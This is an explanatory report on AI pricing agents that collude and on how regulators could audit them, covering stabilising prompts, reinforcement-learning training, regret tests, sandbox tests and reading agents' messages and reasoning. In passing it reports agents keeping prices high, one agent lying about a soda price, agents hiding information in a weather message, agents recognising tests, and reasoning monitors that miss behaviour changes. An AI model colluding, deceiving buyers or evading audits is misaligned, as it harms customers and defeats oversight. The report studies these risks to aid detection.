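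Agents that understood the penalty could still gain by colluding. By Garra's formulas, two sellers that stay at the monopoly price of $1.93 would each earn about 34 a round but lose 16 to the penalty, leaving them with less than the 22 they would earn at the Nash price. But if both charge $1.65, they each keep about 27. The prices near $1.51 in the experiment may therefore depend on the agents not understanding the penalty well. The regulator also had to know the exact Nash price, which a real authority would have to estimate from costs and demand.

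The third seller was a simple program that picked a random price close to $1.47 each round. Both agents responded by charging less than the new Nash price in every run. Adding a competitor therefore had the largest effect, although the program wasn't designed to undercut anyone. Developers can't build a new competitor into an agent, but this result is a reason for governments to make it easy for new sellers to enter markets where a few agents set the prices.

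Seven runs with one model aren't enough to show how large these effects are, but both studies found that penalties reduced collusion more than a written ban or warning did.

### Training agents to keep markets stable

Training could make fair conduct part of the model, so it wouldn't depend on a prompt or a monitor. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) trained a small model to behave better in markets, but they worried mainly about prices that are too low.

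In one of their simulations, five agents sold the same good for a year. Each unit cost them $1, and they paid $2 a day in overheads. Each customer compared a few sellers and bought from the cheapest. When customers compared three, firms running on Gemini 3 Flash cut their prices below cost and 87% of them went bankrupt. With GPT-5.4, 67% did. The survivors then charged more than three times the unit cost. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, no firms went bankrupt and the price was about $1.94.

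Fish and colleagues' sellers tried to avoid price wars, while most of Karten and colleagues' agents started them. Differences between the markets may explain this. Fish and colleagues' sellers offered slightly different products and could look back over 100 rounds. Karten and colleagues' agents sold identical goods and saw only three days of history, so an agent had more to gain from a price cut and less chance to see where it would lead.

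Karten and colleagues first prompted agents never to sell below their unit cost, including overheads, and to hold their prices when competitors cut theirs. They call an agent with this prompt a Stabilizing Firm. The prompt helped when customers saw few sellers. When customers compared all five sellers, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt even if every firm had the prompt.

The researchers then trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The share of firms that survived rose from 21% to 87%. The survival rate of competitors without the stabilising prompt also rose, from zero to 68%. The price settled near $2.00, twice the unit cost.

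Whether $2.00 is a fair price is much less clear. If 30 customers a day divide evenly among five firms, overheads add about 33 cents a unit, so a firm breaks even at roughly $1.33 before tax. Buyers pay about 50% more than that. They may still be better off than with a lone survivor charging $3.42, as happened with Gemini. But in the simulation bankrupt firms never return and no new ones enter, whereas in many real markets a price of $3.42 would attract competitors.

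Karten and colleagues judge success by an Economic Alignment Score, which can't answer this question:

score = (stability + integrity + survival + profit) / 4

Each part of the score runs from 0 to 1. Stability is high when few firms go bankrupt and prices move little, and integrity is high when buyers avoid fraud. Survival, which the researchers call welfare, is the share of firms still in business. Profit is measured relative to the best-scoring agent, and no part of the score rewards low prices.

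In the market with two sellers, every outcome gets full marks on the first three parts if no firm fails, prices are steady and there is no fraud. Profit then decides the ranking. The score is 0.75 at the cost price of $10, 0.97 at the Nash price of $40 and 1.00 at the monopoly price of $55, so a perfectly stable cartel charging the monopoly price would get the top score.

The trained model scored 0.79, the highest of the 20 models tested, compared with 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.38 for GPT-5.4. This is good evidence that a small amount of training can change how a model behaves in a market, but it doesn't show that buyers got a good deal.

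The prompt also combined two instructions that should be judged differently. A rule never to sell below full cost would prevent the crash and still let firms compete down to about $1.33. A rule to hold a higher price when others cut theirs weakens competition, especially if everyone follows it. If competing shops used agents with this second rule, each knowing that the others did too, a court might well see an agreement not to follow price cuts. Karten and colleagues don't report testing the cost floor alone.

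Their other simulation was a market for used cars, where one dishonest seller posed as several. They trained a buyer's agent to spot the fakes, which it did 92% of the time, up from 88%. It still bought from fake sellers in about 11% of cases, and it bought from honest ones only 17% to 33% of the time. This kind of training makes buyers warier, but they miss bargains because other people lie. Training sellers' agents to describe cars truthfully would address the cause.

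A developer could aim for a particular price by choosing the agent's reward. In the two-seller market, an agent rewarded for the combined gain of buyers and sellers tends toward a price of $10. An agent rewarded only for the current round's profit tends toward $40, and one rewarded for long-run profit may reach $55. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning algorithms fit this pattern, since they nearly stopped colluding when they put little weight on future profit.

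But an agent that cares only about today has no reason to pay a refund or keep a supplier's trust. The developer would want it to ignore how rivals will later respond to its prices but still value its future dealings with everyone it trades with. No published experiment seems to have trained a language model to do both.

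## How could anyone check an agent's market conduct?

An agent trained on a conduct rule may still break it, so someone has to check what it does once it is trading. American law has traditionally policed prices by banning backroom deals, as Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains, but when sellers learn on their own to keep prices high, there is no deal to find. An auditor then needs other evidence, and what they can establish depends on whether they can see only the market's prices, the agent itself, or what the agent wrote.

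### Screening prices

Competition authorities already search prices and bids for suspicious patterns, which they call screening. A typical screen flags firms whose bids move together more closely than costs and demand can explain. The CMA uses machine learning and AI agents for screening, including for rigged bids on public contracts, and says it is screening for algorithmic collusion. It treats the results as leads for its lawyers and economists to follow up.

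Innocent firms often produce the same patterns. When crude oil becomes more expensive, every petrol station in town raises its price within days. In the market with two sellers, suppose each unit cost $32.50 to make instead of $10. The Nash price would then be $55, with each firm selling 22.5 units, the same as in a cartel whose unit cost is $10. An auditor who saw the prices and sales but not the costs couldn't tell these markets apart.

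Ordinary price matching causes false alarms too. The two shops in the earlier example charge $21 each when they compete and $42 each when one matches the other's price. A screen for identical prices would flag both cases.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, measured how closely honest bidders' bids can move together. They studied 77,684 bids from 39 bidders over 24 days of auctions on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Many bidders' bids moved closely together even after the researchers allowed for public information. To keep false alarms to 5%, a screen for collusion could flag only pairs of bidders with a correlation above a threshold of 0.50 to 0.81, depending on how the researchers cleaned the data. Collecting more data did not lower this threshold.

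Even a 5% rate of false alarms is a problem when collusion is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 markets are collusive, and a screen catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It would flag 16 collusive markets and 49 others, so about three out of four flags would be wrong.

An auditor who knows what software the sellers use can make a more precise comparison. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) considers firms that use Q-learning and choose its settings either independently or to their joint advantage. In simulations, the two ways of choosing produce different price patterns. An auditor who knows that the sellers use Q-learning can therefore use a standard statistical test to see which pattern a market's prices resemble.

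### The regret test

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose judging a seller by its regret, the extra profit it could have made if its rivals' actions had stayed the same. A competing seller charges whatever earns it the most, given what its rivals are doing. A cartel member could earn more by undercutting the others, at least until they respond, but doesn't.

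The table shows each seller's regret in the market with two sellers, when both sell the same amount.

| Price | Units per seller | Profit-gain index | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | −8 | 506 |
| 40 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 48 | 26 | 0.78 | 36 |
| 55 | 22.5 | 1 | 127 |

The $127 at the monopoly price is the one-round gain from selling more than the cartel allows. The auditor doesn't have to know why a seller didn't undercut its rival, so the dispute over whether Q-learning algorithms punish price cuts doesn't affect the result.

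A price taker does worst on this test. It sells 45 units at cost when it could have sold 22.5 at $32.50 and made a $506 profit. An auditor who applies the test mechanically would fail the seller that is best for buyers. The obvious remedy is to count only the profit a seller could have gained by cutting its price or selling more.

Hartline and colleagues use a stricter measure called calibrated regret. The auditor takes each price the seller charged and finds the single replacement that would have earned the most on those same occasions. The gains from all the replacements are then added up:

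calibrated regret = Σₚ max over q of (1/T) × Σ [profit at q − profit at p]

The inner sum covers the rounds in which the seller charged p, and T is the total number of rounds. A simpler measure compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging one fixed price throughout, but a seller with inside knowledge can hide collusion from it.

In the paper's example, the keenest buyers would pay $100, and two competing sellers with costs of $10 and $20 would charge about $50 and $55. One seller can recognise buyers who would pay at most $50 for either product. It charges them $30 and everyone else $66, the same as its rival. No single price for all buyers would have earned it more, so it passes the simpler test. But it would have earned more by charging $60 every time it charged $66, so it has calibrated regret.

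### The data and the guarantee

The auditor needs to know what price the seller charged in each round, how much it sold, and how likely its algorithm was to choose each possible price. The auditor also needs a range for the seller's cost, but not the exact cost, the code or the rivals' prices.

The probabilities matter because nobody can observe what a seller would have sold at a price it didn't charge. The auditor can estimate those sales if the algorithm sometimes picks prices at random. Suppose the algorithm charges $8 on a random 5% of days. The auditor multiplies the sales on those days by 20, counts the other days as zero, and averages over all the days. Over a long enough period, this gives the right average for daily sales at $8.

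With enough data, a seller whose regret is below a chosen target will pass with, say, 95% probability. A seller whose regret is at least twice the target will fail with the same probability, whatever its cost within the allowed range. If the target were $50, the sellers charging $55 would fail, but those charging $48 would pass while earning 78% of the profit gain from full collusion. To be sure of catching the sellers charging $48, the auditor would have to lower the target to $18.

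A lower target requires much more data. The number of rounds that is certain to be enough is

2 × ln(2k² / α) × (k × p / r)² × (1/m + 1)²

where k is the number of possible prices, p the highest price, r the target, m the lowest probability of any price and α the accepted error rate. Each round here is a sale of at most one unit. Take a shop with ten prices up to $1, each of which it uses at least 2% of the time, and a target of 5 cents. At 95% confidence, the formula gives 1.7 billion customers, at least a fifth of whom would face a random price. This is a worst-case figure, and a later simulation produced usable estimates from a million rounds. Even so, the test suits a large online marketplace much better than a used-car dealer.

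*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes the requirement that a seller try every price. If a seller never charged $9 but sold 40 units at $8, the auditor assumes it could also have sold 40 at $9. This is the worst case for the seller, because sales don't normally rise with price. The seller therefore has to produce enough evidence to clear itself. An agent that settled on one price and never changed it, as many of Lee's did, would probably fail even if the price was competitive.

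### High prices without regret

A seller can pass this test even when market prices are high. The simplest case is unilateral market power. Both sellers charging $40 get a perfect score, though their price is four times their cost.

A seller can also pass the audit because its costs look higher than they are. If the auditor accepts that a unit might cost $32.50, the cartel at $55 has no regret. Hartline and colleagues found in 2025 that ordinary Q-learning can produce this result without anyone intending it. With prices scaled so that buyers pay at most $100, one seller with a cost of $10 settled on a price of $60, above the highest equilibrium price of $50. Its estimated regret was about $1.20 per customer at its true cost, but only $0.30 if the auditor assumed a cost of $30. The researchers recommend that regulators investigate costs before accepting an audit result, and suggest that pricing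 software could log the costs its users enter.

A rival can also lead an innocent seller to charge more. In the earlier coin-flip example, the learning algorithm does its best against a rival that charges $10 or $4, so it has no regret. The rival gives up about $8 a day by not charging $9.98 every day, so an audit would catch the rival. Hartline and colleagues note that the two sellers can't both have zero calibrated regret while prices stay above the competitive level. But they constructed a market in which both sellers pass an audit that uses the simpler measure and still keep prices high. A regulator therefore needs to audit every seller in a market for calibrated regret.

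### Testing the agent itself

An auditor with access to an agent can test it in a simulated market, known as a sandbox, and create situations that haven't come up in the real one. Reading the code is a poor substitute because it may expose trade secrets, and because an auditor can learn little from a neural network's code about how it will behave.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed that an auditor could easily misread the best-known sandbox test, the forced price cut. They ran the test on 1,024 pairs of algorithms whose tables they had filled with random numbers. Even these algorithms returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, compared with 99% for trained ones. They also wrote punishment rules by hand to see what a real threat would look like. One rule cut its price for exactly as long as the rival's cut lasted. An auditor should therefore force price rises as well as cuts, and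 compare the agent with both random and hand-written rules.

A regulator that tested each seller's algorithm against a standard opponent could clear two sellers that were keeping prices high together, because trained Q-learning algorithms mostly stop colluding when they get a new partner. To catch them, it would have to test copies of both algorithms in the same sandbox. Language-model agents don't need to train together to collude, and Lee concludes that the tendency to do so is a property of the model. A test with a stand-in rival should therefore be more informative for them, though prices in Lee's markets with different models still depended heavily on which models were present.

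An auditor can also add a new seller. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compares separate markets with two and three copies of the same model. With the third seller, the profit-gain index fell from 0.98 to 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.56 to 0.27 for GPT-5, so the extra competitor weakened collusion without ending it. Adding the third seller halfway through a run would also show whether the existing sellers cut their prices or wait for the newcomer to raise its own.

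For simple algorithms, the auditor can go further and list every possible response. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) takes pairs of algorithms that have stopped learning and works out what each would charge after every combination of previous prices. With three prices and two sellers, there are nine combinations. In the paper's example of a competitive pair, all nine lead straight to the low price. In its collusive pairs, almost every departure from the high price leads to a round in which both sellers charge the low price, after which they return to the high one.

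Eschenbaum and Meylahn therefore look for a bottleneck, a combination of prices that most paths back to the usual price pass through. Across 1,800 pairs of Q-learning algorithms, the size of the largest bottleneck correlated with the profit-gain index at 0.67. The method needs no information about costs or demand. It can't detect sellers that would punish a price cut forever, because their paths never return to the high price, but learning algorithms rarely do this. A bottleneck might also have nothing to do with punishment, so Eschenbaum and Meylahn treat it as a reason to investigate, not as proof of collusion.

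The method would be very hard to apply to language models. Four sellers with 15 possible prices each and a memory of two rounds already have about 2.6 billion possible price histories. A language model may be given a hundred rounds of prices, and it may answer the same question differently each time.

### Changing the prompt or the model

An easier check is to give a language-model agent several versions of its instructions and compare the prices. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues (2026) did this with a small version of DeepSeek-R1 in the market where the Nash price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is $1.93, averaging 20 runs of 300 rounds for each prompt.

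| Instruction | Average price | Profit-gain index |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| Maximise profit, and your behaviour will be monitored | 1.62 | 0.28 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | 2.07 | 0.01 |

Prices rose under the instruction to avoid collusion, but profits fell because the sellers priced badly. An auditor who looked only at profits would wrongly conclude that the instruction had worked. Riemer and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 responded better to such instructions. In an experiment by Keppo and colleagues, two patient sellers told to avoid collusion charged $1.04, just above their cost of $1. The same kind of instruction can therefore have opposite effects on different models, so an auditor has to test the exact model and prompt that the firm uses.

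Riemer and colleagues want agents to pass behavioural tests before making market decisions. They argue the tests should stay off the public internet and change often, so developers can't train a model to pass them. An agent may still recognise that it is being tested, as models in Vending-Bench often did. Hartline, Long and Zhang compare the problem to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software cut emissions during official tests. A sandbox test can show that an agent is willing to collude, but a clean result doesn't prove that it never will.

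### Reading what the agent wrote

Messages are the best evidence of price fixing and lying. An auditor could have exposed Opus 5.5's lie about the price of soda with only the email and the last invoice. An offer to fix prices is misconduct whatever prices follow. But messages can mislead. The CMA cites research in which agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in an innocent-looking message about the weather.

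Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and someone checking for collusion might look for signs of it there. Lee and Park tested whether this works with nine models, including GPT-5 and two Claude models. Each agent explained its reasoning and set a price in each of 300 rounds. Lee and Park then compared the influences each agent mentioned, such as a competitor's price, with those that statistical tests found in the data. They also compared each agent's stated intentions with its pricing.

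GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of what influenced its prices, scoring 0.94 out of 1, but it still kept them above the Nash level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 colluded the most and scored only 0.68, but its stated intentions matched its behaviour better than any other model's. Across the nine models in two-seller markets, accurate reasoning had no clear relationship to collusion.

An auditor therefore can't treat honest reasoning as a sign of innocence. Such reasoning can still help an investigation, because a model that openly writes that its goal is to keep prices high gives the auditor a lead. The study's weaknesses include having only six runs per model in the three-seller markets and classing any price clearly above the rival's last one as cooperative. The main finding, that a model can reason honestly while keeping prices high, doesn't depend much on exact scores, because one such model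 is enough to show it.

Riemer and colleagues found that an agent's reasoning can also look much the same when its behaviour changes. When they adjusted the DeepSeek model's internal activity to push it towards competition or collusion, the profit-gain index ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, but a language model that read the reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout. None of the seven judge models could track the change. The experiment used a small, artificially altered model, so an ordinary agent's reasoning may be more revealing. But an auditor who finds nothing suspicious in the reasoning still needs to check the prices.

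### Who should do the checking?

The firm that uses an agent knows its costs, the agent's prompt and everyone the agent has written to. The CMA advises firms to examine the data their pricing software uses. But a firm has little reason to look hard for collusion that is making it money.

The agent's developer can run copies of each new model against each other before releasing it, which no single customer is likely to do. But the developer usually doesn't know its customers' costs, and it may not want to upset firms that profit from their agents' power over prices.

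An online marketplace sees every seller's prices and sales, so it could run the regret test, but it may benefit from high prices. In the two-seller market, a 10% commission brings in $90 when sellers charge their cost, $240 at the Nash price and $247.50 at the monopoly price.

A regulator has no such stake and can demand records from every seller, which the regret test requires. It can't examine every market in depth, so it makes sense to screen prices widely and request records where something looks wrong. Developers should test each model before release, and firms should keep the records a regulator would need.

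| Method | What the auditor needs | Where people have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Price screens | Prices or bids, and information about costs and demand | Real markets |
| Regret test | Prices, sales, the probability of each price and a range for costs | Simulations |
| Sandbox tests | A working copy of the agent, its prompt and the data it sees | Simulations |
| Checking messages | Messages, invoices and stock records | Ordinary cartel and fraud cases, and simulated shops run by AI |
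| Reading the reasoning | Reasoning, notes and prices | Simulations |

Hartline, Long and Zhang say that other economists have applied a related test of competitive behaviour to real procurement auctions. No one has yet shown that their own test or the sandbox methods work on a pricing system that a firm uses.

Firms have to save most of these records at the time. A useful log would include each price, the competitors' prices the agent saw, the cost it assumed, its prompt and the model version. The regulator also has to know that the agent it tests is the one that set the prices. A firm could send the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of the software and prompt whenever either changes, which would reveal any later substitution. If the model runs on a developer's servers, only the developer can keep old versions available for testing.

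### When a shared model changes

A firm that passes an audit in March may be using a different model in April. If hundreds of competing shops use the same model, an update can change all their prices in the same week. A screen for collusion might then flag the shops as a cartel, even though they changed nothing themselves.

Copies of one model can also act alike between updates. Xu and colleagues had 20 models bid in simulated auctions, each with three different prompts. After controlling for the features of each order, they found that bids from two copies of the same model correlated at 0.053, compared with almost zero for different models. That effect is small, but Lee's Gemini sellers all opened at exactly $3.00. An auditor who finds the same behaviour in 200 shops that use the same model therefore has much weaker evidence of an agreement than if 200 managers had chosen it separately.

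Developers could make updates much easier to audit by releasing them in stages. Suppose a developer gives a new model to the shops in 50 randomly chosen towns a month before the shops in 50 other towns get it. A rise in wholesale prices would affect both groups, so if prices rose only in the towns with the new model, the update would be the likely cause. The developer would have to choose whole towns rather than individual shops, because a shop with the old model might raise its prices in response to a neighbour with the new one.
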